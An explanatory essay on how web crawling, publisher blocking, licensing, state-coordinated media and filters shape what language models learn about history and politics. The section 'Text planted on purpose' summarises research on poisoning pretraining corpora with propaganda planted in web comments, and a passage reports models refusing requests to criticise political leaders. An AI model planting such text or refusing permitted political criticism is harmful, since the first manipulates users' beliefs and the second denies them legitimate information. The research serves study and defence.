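# Who decides what AI systems learn about history, civics and politics

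## How training data is assembled and where values enter

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting a likely next token, which is a word or part of a word. It learns to do this from trillions of tokens, mostly from web pages. Unless the model looks the information up, its answers about the causes of a civil war or the powers of a constitutional court come from that text. People choose the text through training-data curation, which means collecting, filtering, weighting, labelling and adding text before a model trains on it.

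Little of this work aims at civic content, meaning text about history, government, law, rights, citizenship and political disputes. Engineers mostly want to remove spam and raise models' test scores. But a rule written against spam can still discard more pages from one side of a political dispute than from the other. That is a form of value selection, which means any curation choice, intended or not, that favours some values or viewpoints over others. Value selection is hardest to avoid with a contested concept, one whose proper meaning people can reasonably dispute. For example, some people hold that democracy is rule by the majority, and others that it requires rights no majority can vote away. Anyone who wants to keep "good explanations of democracy" has to favour one account or find a way to keep several.

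Suppose a small museum in an invented country puts up a 900-word web page in English, about 1,200 tokens, called "How our republic began". The page quotes the declaration of independence at length, reproduces a slur from a pamphlet of the time, and argues that the founding was only half democratic because the first constitution barred a minority from voting. The fullest public account of how developers process such pages for training comes from Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, who released the data and code behind an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Many developers keep their data and code private. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) observed that knowledge of how to select data well was concentrated in a few organisations, many of which do not share it.

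### Into the archive

The museum is the first to decide whether crawlers, programs that fetch web pages automatically, may collect its pages. A site owner can specify which crawlers may fetch which pages in a file called robots.txt, placed at the root of the website. OpenAI announced its support for this convention in August 2023, according to *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets* (2025). Common Crawl is a public web archive from which developers make many training corpora, and its *Frequently Asked Questions* explain that two lines in robots.txt block its crawler. The file only works on operators who choose to obey it. A government can also affect what crawlers find, by publishing its own version of the founding or by ordering a page offline.

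Common Crawl is a small nonprofit whose web data has been used to train many language models. Gil Elbaz, who had earlier co-founded a company that Google bought, set it up in 2007. According to Common Crawl's *About* page, his family's foundation is the main funder and about 18 people work there. It releases a new crawl roughly once a month, free to anyone. The latest, described in *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), holds 2.20 billion pages from 41.2 million hosts. Common Crawl also cites a Mozilla Foundation study which found that at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 were trained on filtered versions of its data. Hall's *There is no posttraining data commons* (2026) reports that the largest developers seem to have moved on to their own crawlers, while open models still depend on Common Crawl and other public collections for the vast majority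 of their pre-training text.

Common Crawl selects pages based on how websites link to one another, and nobody there assesses the history on them. *URL seeds* (Sebastian, 2024), a thread on the archive's mailing list, describes the crawl as a stratified sample in which each registered domain is a stratum. The number of pages the crawler takes from a domain depends on its "harmonic centrality", a measure of how close the site lies to the core of the web's link network. A national broadcaster might therefore have thousands of pages in a crawl and a museum three. Common Crawl also leaves hate speech in the archive because researchers who study it may need it, according to a Mozilla Foundation explainer on generative AI. It leaves filtering to the archive's users.

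### From archive to corpus

Dataset makers, rather than the model's developer, often decide which pages to leave out. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how Marin, an open model project, assembled 152 existing datasets. Most of the text came from a few organisations, including the Allen Institute, Nvidia and Hugging Face. If one of them dropped a museum's page, Marin inherits that decision. Marin also downloads the data from wherever its creators host it, so anything they take down will be missing from later downloads.

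The first step is text extraction. Web pages are written in code, so a program has to separate the article from the menus, advertisements and buttons. Programs differ in what they keep, and the museum's page could lose a caption or a footnote at this step.

Language detection is stricter. Ettinger and colleagues keep a document only if a classifier scores it at least 0.65 for English. Another developer's pipeline, described in *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), keeps only pages confidently identified as English or Chinese. If the museum had written its page in the country's own language, both pipelines would have discarded it, and the resulting models would have learned about the country's founding largely from English or Chinese sources, which probably no one intended.

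Cruder rules run alongside.

C4, Google's filtered version of Common Crawl, left out every page containing any word on a list of a few hundred obscenities. The Mozilla Foundation warns that such lists also risk excluding LGBTQIA+ content, and the museum's page could be excluded in the same way because it quotes a slur. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* adds a classifier for "sensitive content", a label that could cover pornography or politics. Most rules are more routine. Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion documents, and their limits on length alone removed 40% of them. After the checks for symbols, repetition and English, about 38.7 billion remained.

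Two thirds of those were exact copies of something else in the pool, and removing them left 12.8 billion. Removing near-copies then brought the count down to 9.8 billion. This step scores two documents by dividing the number of short token sequences they share by the number that occur in either, with a target threshold of 0.80. If a ministry copied the museum's page and rewrote one sentence to say that the minority "did not take part" in the vote, the two versions would score about 0.95. The team processed the documents in 32 separate batches. If both versions fell into the same batch, only the more recently crawled one would stay, without anyone comparing the sentences. The last step cuts long passages that recur across documents, which could remove the declaration and leave only the museum's argument about it.

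A quality filter then scores the remaining documents, usually by how closely they resemble examples that somebody picked as good. The Olmo pipeline discards the bottom 40% within each topic. Albalak and colleagues point out that every such method has two parts, a function that scores each document and a rule for acting on the score. The target can be as definite as a language or as vague as "high-quality". In a newer approach, described in *Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs*, Liang (2026) has a language model follow a written specification of useful training data, either extracting a page's text or discarding the page. From the same pool of pages, this yielded 13.5 times as many tokens as DCLM, a widely used filtered corpus. Outsiders can at least read and dispute a written specification if the developer publishes it.

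The developer decides how often each surviving page appears in training, and in the Olmo mixture the best pages appear up to seven times. Ettinger and colleagues sorted the web text into 24 topics and divided each topic into 20 bands of quality. To set each topic's share, they trained many tiny models on different mixtures, tested them all, fitted a regression that predicts test results from the mixture, and solved for the mixture with the best predicted average. That mixture gave much larger shares to science, mathematics and software, which left less for the other topics as a group. The choice of tests was enough to cause this, whether or not anyone thought history mattered less. When the team optimised for question answering, mathematics or code separately, it got a different mixture each time.

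The topic classifier is imprecise. In a test sample, it found 57% of the documents that belonged under "History and Geography", compared with 90% for "Food and Dining", so the museum's page could easily be weighted as if it belonged to another topic. Training used 3.15 billion web documents, about one in eighty of those that entered the selection process.

### Why keeping everything is also a choice

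Developers cannot avoid selecting data by training on the whole web. Thompson (2022) pointed out in *Which percentage of the web is contained in common crawl* that the web has no boundary, because servers compose many pages on the fly according to the visitor, the date and the address requested. Any finite collection therefore needs a stopping rule, and Common Crawl's rule favours well-linked sites. Common Crawl acknowledges that English is overrepresented in its data, and since December 2024 it has invited speakers of other languages to submit web addresses.

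Duplicates raise the same difficulty. A developer who keeps every copy weights each text by how often people have reposted it, which favours whoever publishes most. The ministry's version of the founding, on two hundred regional websites, would count two hundred times. Relying on the crowd to select pages also introduces a slant. OpenAI built the corpus for GPT-2, an early model, from pages linked on Reddit with at least three upvotes, and Held notes in the lecture slides *Data, Data, and Data* that this favoured genres popular on Reddit, such as news. A developer who declines to filter still trains the model on somebody's selection, though they may have a cleaner conscience than one who filters for a political result.

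### From corpus to assistant

Pre-training is the first and longest stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token across the whole corpus. The museum's 1,200 tokens are about one five-billionth of the corpus's 5.93 trillion. At that scale a single page seldom matters, but a claim repeated across thousands of pages does. Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In the Mozilla Foundation's example, a base model given "What is Mozilla?" might continue with "What is Firefox?"

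Mid-training, the last part of pre-training, uses less text, selected more carefully. The Olmo team used 100 billion tokens, chosen to improve mathematics, coding, question answering, instruction following and step-by-step reasoning. Under a quarter came from ordinary web pages. Other models wrote much of the rest, including questions and answers based on Wikipedia and Reddit. The museum's page is probably not included at this stage, but if a Wikipedia editor had used it as a source, its claim about the vote might appear in one of those questions and answers.

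Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. According to Hall, "Pretraining consumes documents, while posttraining consumes tasks." In the classic version, described by the Mozilla Foundation, hired workers follow the developer's instructions to write example answers and then rank the model's own attempts. A second model learns to predict the rankings, and further training pushes the assistant towards answers predicted to rank highly. Models now do some of the writing and ranking, and some developers also train on a model constitution, a written statement of the values they want the model to have. When a student asks whether a republic's founding was democratic, choices made in post-training strongly influence whether the assistant says yes, says no or describes the dispute. A government that regulates what chatbots may tell its citizens has its most direct influence at this stage.

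### What a model knows, asserts and treats as good

People often confuse three properties of a model. It knows a fact, such as who could vote in the republic's first election, if some reasonable prompt will bring it out. It asserts a claim if it states it as true in its own voice when a user asks in the ordinary way. It endorses something if it consistently treats it as good, for instance by calling the voting ban a defect whenever it drafts a lesson or compares constitutions. "Endorse" here describes only a pattern in the output, whether or not the model has any inner conviction.

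The information a model has learned often differs from what its answers include or endorse. Its answers can accurately describe the founders' case for the ban without presenting that case as sound. They can also consistently omit a massacre that the model has learned about. Researchers therefore can't reliably infer a model's political leanings from a quiz on historical facts, or its factual knowledge from a questionnaire about its opinions.

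The distinction also explains why leaving a text out of the training data differs from training a model not to repeat it. If every page about the voting ban fails a filter, the model doesn't learn about the ban, and rephrasing the question won't help; someone has to supply the text. A famous fact is hard to omit by accident because it appears in so many places. Common Crawl cites a 2025 conference paper that found almost no loss of general knowledge in models whose developers respected robots.txt. A fact recorded by only one museum, in one language, is much easier to omit by accident.

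The Mozilla Foundation argues that fine-tuning (further training of a finished base model) can suppress what a model learned in pre-training but does not fully remove it, partly because the usual method penalises the fine-tuned model for drifting too far from the base model. A suppressed fact may therefore resurface when a question is worded differently. Users can also notice a refusal and look elsewhere, whereas a gap in the training data is harder to notice because the model may fill it with a confident guess.

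If an assistant tells that student that everyone could vote, the cause might be a link ranking, a language threshold, a benchmark or an instruction to the people who ranked the answers. A different organisation might have been responsible for each. The Mozilla Foundation raises this problem about a chatbot that makes racist remarks, asking whether the blame lies with the provider of the pre-trained model or with the company that fine-tuned it. For history, civics and politics, the questions to settle are who in fact decides what the models learn and who should answer for it.

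## How publishers, archives and states determine which texts can be collected

Developers can filter only the text that crawlers collect. Crawlers miss much of the political and historical record because some newspapers refuse them access, some libraries have not scanned their holdings, and some governments keep subjects out of the press. Developers' code does not record these decisions, so the Olmo team could publish every filter it used and still not know which accounts of an election were missing before filtering began.

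### Publishers who turn crawlers away

A robots.txt file can set different rules for crawlers with different purposes. OpenAI's GPTBot collects text for training, while ChatGPT-User fetches pages to answer users' questions, and a newspaper may admit ChatGPT-User but refuse GPTBot. These refusals seem to work. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, cite tests in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl all obeyed the file. They also note that if a developer trains on its users' conversations, an article fetched by ChatGPT-User could enter the training data even if the newspaper refuses GPTBot.

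In September 2025 Bouchaud and Ramaciotti collected the robots.txt files of the million most visited websites, using a list based on Chrome users' browsing. Of these sites, 10.6% blocked GPTBot completely and 9.5% blocked Common Crawl's crawler. The share blocking GPTBot was 25.2% among the thousand most popular sites and 4.0% among shopping sites. Many publishers also object in ways that a crawler cannot easily read. According to earlier research that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite, robots.txt files restricted about 5% of the C4 corpus, but the figure rose to 45% when websites' terms of service were included.

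Blocking by news outlets follows a political pattern. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti checked 3,668 outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check, a rating site, had graded for political leaning and factual accuracy, and found that 34.2% blocked GPTBot. The rate was 58.0% for outlets graded neutral, 19.6% for left-leaning outlets and 4.1% for right-leaning ones. Of the outlets with a high grade for factual reporting, 55.4% blocked GPTBot, compared with 3.7% of those with a low grade.

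Suppose a crawler visits 300 news outlets of equal size, 100 of each leaning, and obeys every block. It collects text from about 42 neutral outlets, 80 left-leaning and 96 right-leaning, so the neutral share of the news text falls from a third to under a fifth. This can happen without anyone intending it. A subscription newspaper has an archive to sell, while the publisher of a campaigning site wants its message to spread, and these motives may be enough to explain why they treat crawlers differently.

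The evidence for a difference between left- and right-leaning sites is weaker than the evidence for a difference between centrist and strongly partisan ones. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also checked 15,200 domains that earlier researchers had graded by the party registration of the Twitter users who shared them. Among these, 18.5% of balanced domains blocked GPTBot, compared with 7.3% of strongly left-leaning domains and 7.0% of strongly right-leaning ones. In September 2022, before the wave of blocking, 2.6% of balanced domains and 3.0% of skewed ones blocked Common Crawl's crawler.

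It is harder to tell how much this has changed actual corpora. FineWeb is an English corpus that the company Hugging Face filters from Common Crawl. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report that the share of its tokens from highly factual outlets fell from 0.46% in a 2020 release to 0.26% in a 2025 release. The share from the "hyperpartisan" right rose from 19.3% to 24.8%, and from the hyperpartisan left from 18.9% to 22.4%.

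Bouchaud and Ramaciotti do not say what these are percentages of, and the base is very unlikely to be the same for all of them. The 0.46% could well be a share of all the text in the release. The 19.3% almost certainly is not, because shopping, the largest category among the million most visited sites, makes up only 18.6% of them, and right-wing journalism is not a bigger part of the web than shopping. The partisan figures probably cover only text from outlets with a political grade, which is a small part of the corpus. The paper's discussion section also reports much larger relative rises (54.6% for the left and 43.5% for the right, comparing the periods before and after 2023) than its results section (18.6% and 28.8%). The direction of the change is therefore more credible than its size. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti do not infer that blocking caused it.

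Blocking a crawler does not remove the pages an archive has already collected. Over a fifth of the text crawled before 2024 in FineWeb's educational subset comes from domains that now block Common Crawl. Developers can still train on those older copies, so the blocks should mostly reduce coverage of recent events.

*New Research Shows AI Systems That Shape Public Discourse Face Growing Risk* (2026) makes the political claim more forcefully. In this press release, the political consultancy PSG Consulting and an allied advocacy organisation, Innovating for the Public Good, summarise a study they published. For the study, Dewey Square Group, a Washington public affairs firm, tested the rules for 27 crawlers at 153 American news and political outlets. Crawlers could reach less than 40% of the material at centre-left outlets, nearly 80% at far-right outlets and about 90% at sites with a "very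 low" accuracy grade.

Dewey Square concludes that the largest single source of training data is "structurally skewed", but it measured permissions at 153 outlets, not the text in any archive. Like Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, it took its grades from Media Bias/Fact Check, so agreement between the two studies doesn't confirm which outlets are accurate or partisan. Both studies find that the outlets with the best accuracy grades are the most closed.

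### Publishers who sell access

A publisher that blocks crawlers may be doing so to get paid. *AI Licensing Tracker*, a running list kept by the trade site Everything-PR, counts more than 40 publicly reported deals, most of them with OpenAI. The largest buyers and sellers are often in court at the same time. News Corp, The New York Times, CNN and Reddit each license their text to one AI company while suing another. The Brazilian newspaper Folha de S.Paulo sued OpenAI and settled in May 2026 with a licensing agreement.

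Because of these deals, two developers who crawl the web on the same day can collect text from different newspapers. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that The Wall Street Journal, The Washington Post, Bild and Le Monde allowed OpenAI's crawlers but explicitly refused others.

AI companies' payments for content have gone mainly to large, established publishers. In May 2024, OpenAI signed a five-year agreement with News Corp that Everything-PR values at $250 million or more. Semafor's *AI companies freeze out partisan media* (2024) described the sellers up to then as establishment outlets ranging from centre-left to centre-right. More ideological outlets, especially on the right, seemed unlikely to get such offers. The Daily Wire, a conservative site, told Semafor that it allowed AI crawlers partly so that AI would not end up with "all of the same biases as the establishment press". The Daily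 Caller and the Washington Examiner, also conservative, blocked them.

PSG Consulting and Innovating for the Public Good argue that licences do not correct the imbalance on the open web, because developers can often get conservative text from both the open web and licences, but can get centre-left text that is blocked from crawlers only through licences. They are right about the number of routes, but that does not determine how much of each kind of text is used in training. A developer might repeat a licensed newspaper archive several times in training and use each free partisan page once. The open web over-represents partisan outlets, licences over-represent big established ones, and the large developers do not publish how heavily they weight each source, which would show which effect is greater. A small local paper that blocks crawlers and has no licence is left out altogether. Brookings'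 *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026) warns that the prices and terms now being set will be difficult to change later.

### Records that never reached the web

Common Crawl's archive starts in 2008 and holds only a sample of the web since then. *Common Crawl's Impact on Generative AI* (Baack, 2024) quotes Common Crawl's main crawl engineer, who calls the archive "very, very small" compared with the number of web addresses known to exist.

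Older material can be collected only if somebody later put it online. In the museum's invented country, suppose a provincial newspaper reported how officials kept the minority away from the polls, and then closed in 1960. Those reports can reach a model only if a library kept the issues, paid to scan them, converted the images into text and posted the text where crawlers are allowed to read it. A government gazette is more likely to be preserved and posted this way than a small opposition paper. If villagers passed on their memories of the election by word of mouth, someone has to record and transcribe them first.

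Copyright removes a different part of the record for developers who want to avoid legal risk. It does not stop a crawler by itself, and most large corpora contain a great deal of copyrighted text. The Signpost (2025), Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, reported on Common Corpus, which its creators call the largest open dataset for pre-training. It holds about two trillion tokens of text that is free of copyright or openly licensed, roughly a third of the size of the Olmo corpus. Because copyright expires with age, a collection like this covers some periods better than others. In the United States, books from before 1931 are free to use, but most political writing from the later twentieth century is not. Training data limited to free text would include the suffragettes' own pamphlets, but its material on the Cold War would come largely from government documents and encyclopedia articles.

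Language is the third gap, and probably the largest. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that English is the main language of 50.5% of the million most visited sites, followed by Japanese at 6.2% and Spanish at 6.0%. The list undercounts Chinese because few people in China use Chrome. Common Crawl has a similar mix, with more German. The program that classifies its pages by language recognises only about 160 of the roughly 7,000 languages people speak, so pages in the others are hard even to count.

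When a language has little text online, one prolific institution can supply a large part of it. That institution is often the state, whose outlets are well funded and usually free to read. *AI Amplified Narratives* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, reports that chatbots that search the web frequently send users to state media because prominent Western outlets are behind paywalls. The report covers live search, but crawlers that collect training data meet the same paywalls.

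### State-coordinated media in training corpora

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), published in Nature, provides the most thorough evidence on what states contribute. It reports six linked studies, five of them about China. It defines state-coordinated media as news that a government has scripted or selected, whoever publishes it. The team assembled two collections of this news. One contains 530,694 newspaper articles, some from commercial papers, that earlier research had traced to government scripts. The other contains 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought.

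Waight and colleagues first looked for the same wording in CulturaX, a public multilingual corpus derived from Common Crawl. CulturaX includes about 189 million documents in Chinese. They compared documents by their five-word sequences, using cosine similarity. The score is 0 if two documents share no sequence and 1 if they contain the same sequences in the same proportions. Two articles that each contain 500 different sequences and have 100 in common would score 100/500, or 0.2, the threshold for a match. Two research assistants checked samples by hand, and the stricter one judged that 85.6% of the pairs just above the threshold involved copying.

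By this test, 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX, matched state-coordinated media. The rate was between 3.28% and 23.98% for pages that mentioned political leaders or institutions, depending on the keyword, and close to the average for pages about football or the weather. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who excluded all of those sites would still collect most of the material, because others had reposted or reused it.

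Waight and colleagues found about 41 times as many matches (3.1 million) as documents from Chinese Wikipedia. This comparison overstates the gap, because it counts state media wording copied anywhere on the web but only counts Wikipedia pages on Wikipedia's own site, and people copy Wikipedia too. When the team searched for Wikipedia's wording in the same way, state-coordinated media had 12 times as many matches, which is still a large difference given how highly developers value Wikipedia. Most matching pages share only a passage with a state article rather than reprinting it.

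OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so the team tested indirectly whether their models had been trained on such text. It chose 1,000 phrases of 20 words that best distinguished state-coordinated media from other Chinese text, and 1,000 phrases typical of the other text. It gave each model the first ten words of a phrase and counted the phrase as memorised if the model's continuation nearly matched the real ending. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus, completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the ordinary phrases. The team estimated that the state phrases were less predictable than the ordinary ones, so the models did not complete them simply because they were easier to guess.

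These percentages do not measure how much state media the models' training data contained, because the team chose the phrases that models were most likely to memorize. Reproducing a slogan also does not show that a model's answers endorse it.

### What additional state media does to a model

For that, Waight and colleagues ran an experiment in which they continued the pre-training of Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese, on Chinese documents. Training a large model many times on different mixtures would have been ideal, but the cost was prohibitive. They trained three versions. The first was trained on news that the government had scripted, and the second on news from state-controlled outlets that the government had not scripted, with similar topics, dates and lengths. The third was trained on ordinary CulturaX pages from which the team had removed matches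 with state-coordinated media.

The team trained each version on up to 64,000 documents, saving a copy after every 6,400. They then gave every copy the same training in English to follow instructions and asked it 144 political questions about China. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the answer of the original Llama model, which had received only the instruction training. A score of 50% would mean no difference.

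After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time in Chinese. The other two kinds of text also raised this rate, but by less. Asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on 64,000 ordinary web pages both answered that it is. The version trained on unscripted news answered that it is not and described a hybrid system. The version trained on scripted news answered that "China is a democratic country" and cited "people's democracy", the Communist Party's term. Democracy is a contested concept, and changing the training text was enough to replace one conception of it with another in the model's answers.

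The comparison between scripted and unscripted news is the most informative part, because both came from state-controlled outlets and covered similar events. This comparison suggests that the government's wording has an effect beyond that of Chinese news in general. The effect was strongest for questions in Chinese. It also appeared in Japanese and, more weakly, in Korean, whose scripts share some tokens with Chinese, and answers in English shifted too.

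The size of the effect is a poor guide to its size in commercial models. A model tends to be influenced most by the text it was trained on last, which here was state news. Llama 2 had also been trained on almost no other Chinese text, whereas a commercial model would have been trained on a great deal. The 80% figure measures how often an answer was more favourable, not by how much. Waight and colleagues present the experiment as evidence of a plausible mechanism, and they obtained similar results with the later Llama 3.1.

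### The same question in two languages

If Chinese text mostly affects answers in Chinese, a commercial model trained on a lot of state-coordinated media should describe the Chinese government more favourably in Chinese than in English. The team tested this prediction on GPT-3.5 in a preregistered experiment. Nine research assistants compared pairs of answers to the same question, one originally in Chinese and one in English, both translated into the same language. They did not know which was which. For 70 questions about China, they picked the originally Chinese answer as more favourable 75.3% of the time. For questions about other subjects, the figure was 52.8%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

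With a language model as judge and a larger set of questions, the figures for China were 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o, 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for Claude Opus. The gap was bigger for each company's larger model. Some models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but there was no clear pattern for the United States or Britain. This is roughly what one would expect if Chinese state media were the source, since they are friendlier to Moscow than to Washington.

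Real users' questions produced the same gap. The team used 822 questions from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and 130 from Chinese question-and-answer sites, all mentioning Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. It also found that half of Chinese-speaking users' political requests to ChatGPT were for text, such as school essays and work documents, and 30% were for information or opinions. A slant in the answers can therefore end up in a student's civics essay with no indication that it came from a government ministry.

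Answers differ less between languages than between some developers' models. When the team compared DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, with GPT-4o, DeepSeek's answers were more favourable to China for 99% of the questions.

The last of the six studies asked whether the pattern holds outside China. A fair test needs countries whose language few outsiders write in, since Spanish text about any one government, for example, comes from twenty countries. Waight and colleagues found 37 countries where at least 70% of the language's speakers live and whose language the models write well enough. They asked four models about 134 questions per country, in English and in the local language, and compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index. The models tended to be more favourable to those in power in the local language than in English when the country's press was less free. In the countries with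 the freest press, the language made little difference or the local-language answers were slightly more critical.

This result is a correlation, and countries with a free press differ from the others in many ways, including wealth and the amount of independent text online. Two checks make some other explanations less likely. The pattern mostly held when the team used Spanish or Chinese instead of English as the comparison language. It did not appear for questions about the United States and China in the same local languages, so a general tendency to describe governments more politely in those languages does not explain it.

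### Other explanations

Waight and colleagues concede that each study, taken alone, has other, perhaps more innocent explanations. People who write in Chinese may view China more favourably than people who write in English, even without state influence. The experiment with Llama gives this some support, since even ordinary web pages made the model's answers more favourable to China. The team replies that its collections capture only part of the state's intervention and almost none of its indirect effects, such as what journalists avoid writing. The study can trace a scripted article by matching its text across the web, but censorship, as when an editor drops an investigation, leaves no text to match.

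Companies' later training could also contribute. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, describes a separate test by the Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta set up. From Australia, the board sent ten models identical requests for criticism of political leaders. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of those about freer countries. Several refusals mentioned laws against insulting a monarch. A model that is cautious for this reason will look pro-government even if it was trained on no state news, and safety training may strengthen this caution.

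The evidence that training data is the cause comes from the six studies taken together. Models have been trained on the material, further training on it shifts a model in the expected direction, and commercial models lean that way in the languages where it is most common. The studies lack a commercial model trained without the material, which only the developers could provide. Osmonbekov notes that neither Waight and colleagues nor the Oversight Board found that Beijing had deliberately manipulated the American companies' models. Waight and colleagues believe that the influence so far has been indirect and unintended.

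They also doubt that only governments have this influence. They expect an institution to have the most influence when it publishes a great deal, phrases its key ideas consistently, and writes in a language that has little text online and is spoken mainly in one country. A health ministry can meet all these conditions. In a smaller study of 41 vaccination schedules from around the world, the team found strong signs that public health bodies had influenced models' answers in the same way. Few people would want a developer to filter out that material, so a developer can't decide whether to keep a text based only on whether it comes from the state.

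### Whether newer models differ

The team collected the audit answers for the human comparison in November 2023 and those for the 37 countries in early 2025. The team explains in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* that companies had essentially retired every model in the paper by the time Nature published it. The team therefore repeated the main tests on newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.

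The findings held. Messing, who co-wrote the paper, reports a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers in the local language, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Every newer model was still more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English, so any attempts developers made during those two years to remove the difference did not succeed. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable of nine models in both languages.

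Messing also found that the newer models complete far more of the state-coordinated phrases from memory. This is unsurprising, since larger models generally memorise more, but some of the increase may come from the method. According to *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the project's website, the team instructed the new models to continue the text without commentary and allowed them answers four times as long. It then counted a match anywhere in the answer, whereas the original test counted only matches at the beginning. The team rescored the older models by the looser rule, but those models' answers were shorter and so had fewer chances to match.

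When the team repeated the international comparison, it left out every question that a model refused to answer, which it had not done in the paper. *Cross-National Audit*, another page on the site, reports refusal rates of 2.5% for GPT-5.5 and 33.6% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The refused questions are probably the most sensitive ones, so DeepSeek's result is based on a milder set of questions than GPT-5.5's. This matters much less for the American models with few refusals.

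### Text planted on purpose

State-coordinated media entered the corpora as a by-product of propaganda aimed at human readers, but someone could also write text for the crawlers to collect. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, examined whether text that outsiders add to other people's websites, for instance in public comments, would end up in a training corpus. They simulated the additions on stored copies of web pages, to avoid harming real sites, and ran the pages through the same kind of filters as the Olmo team's.

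Most of the planted text never reached the corpus. Many pages have no place for comments, text extraction drops some of what visitors write, and the filters discard most of the remaining pages. Graf and colleagues estimate that an attempt to plant text on a random page has a 0.13% chance of reaching the corpus. The web is so large that 0.13% of its pages would outnumber all the Wikipedia articles in the Olmo team's data, which make up 0.067% of the documents. Quality filters offer little protection because they score whole pages and were not designed to detect a few planted sentences at the bottom of a respectable article.

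Graf and colleagues tested the effect of such text by training small models on corpora containing traces of material that favoured one company over a competitor. The base models picked up the preference. Ordinary post-training then weakened it, more so in larger models, leaving about 40% of the effect in the smallest model and less than 15% in the two largest. The largest had 1.3 billion parameters, a tenth of the size of the Llama model that Waight and colleagues used, and the topics were cars, aircraft and vaccines. It remains unclear how well a political message would survive in a full-sized commercial model.

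The estimate is also limited because it relies on a single set of filters and on Common Crawl as a stand-in for the companies' private crawlers, and it may overlook protections that websites use against automated posting. Graf and colleagues identify open models and models trained on languages with few pages online as the most exposed. The developers of open models have published the exact rules that a propagandist would need to satisfy, and in a language with few pages online, the same amount of planted text makes up a larger share of the training data.

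Some remedies are simple. Website owners can moderate comments or require people to log in, and developers can separate what visitors wrote from what the site published. Neither measure would affect a ministry that publishes its version of events for free on its own websites.

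## How filters decide which pages are kept

Filters discard nearly all of the text that crawlers collect. To train GPT-3, the 2020 model on which it built the first ChatGPT, OpenAI filtered 45 terabytes of Common Crawl text down to 570 gigabytes, a loss of almost 99% (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*). When a filter is that strict, a modest gap between two groups' chances of passing can greatly change the mix of text that remains.

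Suppose city and rural residents of a country each write 5,000 pages about its politics. If a filter passes 12% of the city pages and 6% of the rural ones, 600 and 300 remain, so city residents now supply two thirds of the text instead of half. The split depends only on the ratio of the pass rates, so rates of 80% and 40% would give the same result. A filter that rejects few pages from either group does much less harm. If it rejected 6% of the city pages and 12% of the rural ones, 4,700 and 4,400 would remain, a split of 52% to 48%. Each further filter can add to the imbalance. A second one with the same two-to-one ratio as the first would raise the city share from two thirds to four fifths.

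### Word blocklists

The simplest filter is a blocklist like C4's, which discards a whole page if it contains a single listed word, whatever the context. The C4 list began as a way to keep rude suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete. It includes "sex" as well as slurs and pornographic terms, so the filter discards an article on sex discrimination law.

Long documents are the most likely to be removed. If one word in 100,000 of ordinary political writing were on the list, a 900-word page would have just under a 1% chance of removal, and a 90,000-word memoir or inquiry report would have a 59% chance.

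*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge et al., 2021) audited C4's blocklist by comparing the corpus with a version built without the blocklist. The researchers sorted 100,000 of the discarded documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others contained scientific, medical, legal and political texts.

Dodge and colleagues then searched for 22 kinds of identity term. The filter was more likely to remove pages that mentioned a sexual orientation than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. The researchers read a sample of the removed pages and judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual. Some of the removed text was legislative discussion of same-sex marriage, which is part of the public record of a political dispute.

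In the best-known result, the blocklist removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. Dodge and colleagues assigned each page to its most probable variety of English using a statistical model that other researchers had trained on 60 million tweets, matched by location to US census data. A model trained on tweets will misjudge many web pages, and dialect is a loose guide to who wrote something, but these errors seem unlikely to account for a gap this wide.

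The blocklist explains less of the final imbalance than these rates suggest. African American English made up 0.07% of C4, and the removal rates imply that it would have made up only about 0.11% without the list. Most of the scarcity came from earlier causes, such as what people publish on websites, which sites Common Crawl visits and which pages the English detector accepts.

Dodge and colleagues recommended that developers stop using blocklists, partly because people can express hatred without using any listed word. Some developers still use them. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes a mainly German model for phones and a profanity filter that removed 0.9% of the documents that reached it in one Common Crawl release. A filter with a low average removal rate can still have a high rate for a small group, as the blocklist did in C4, where it removed about 6% of all pages.

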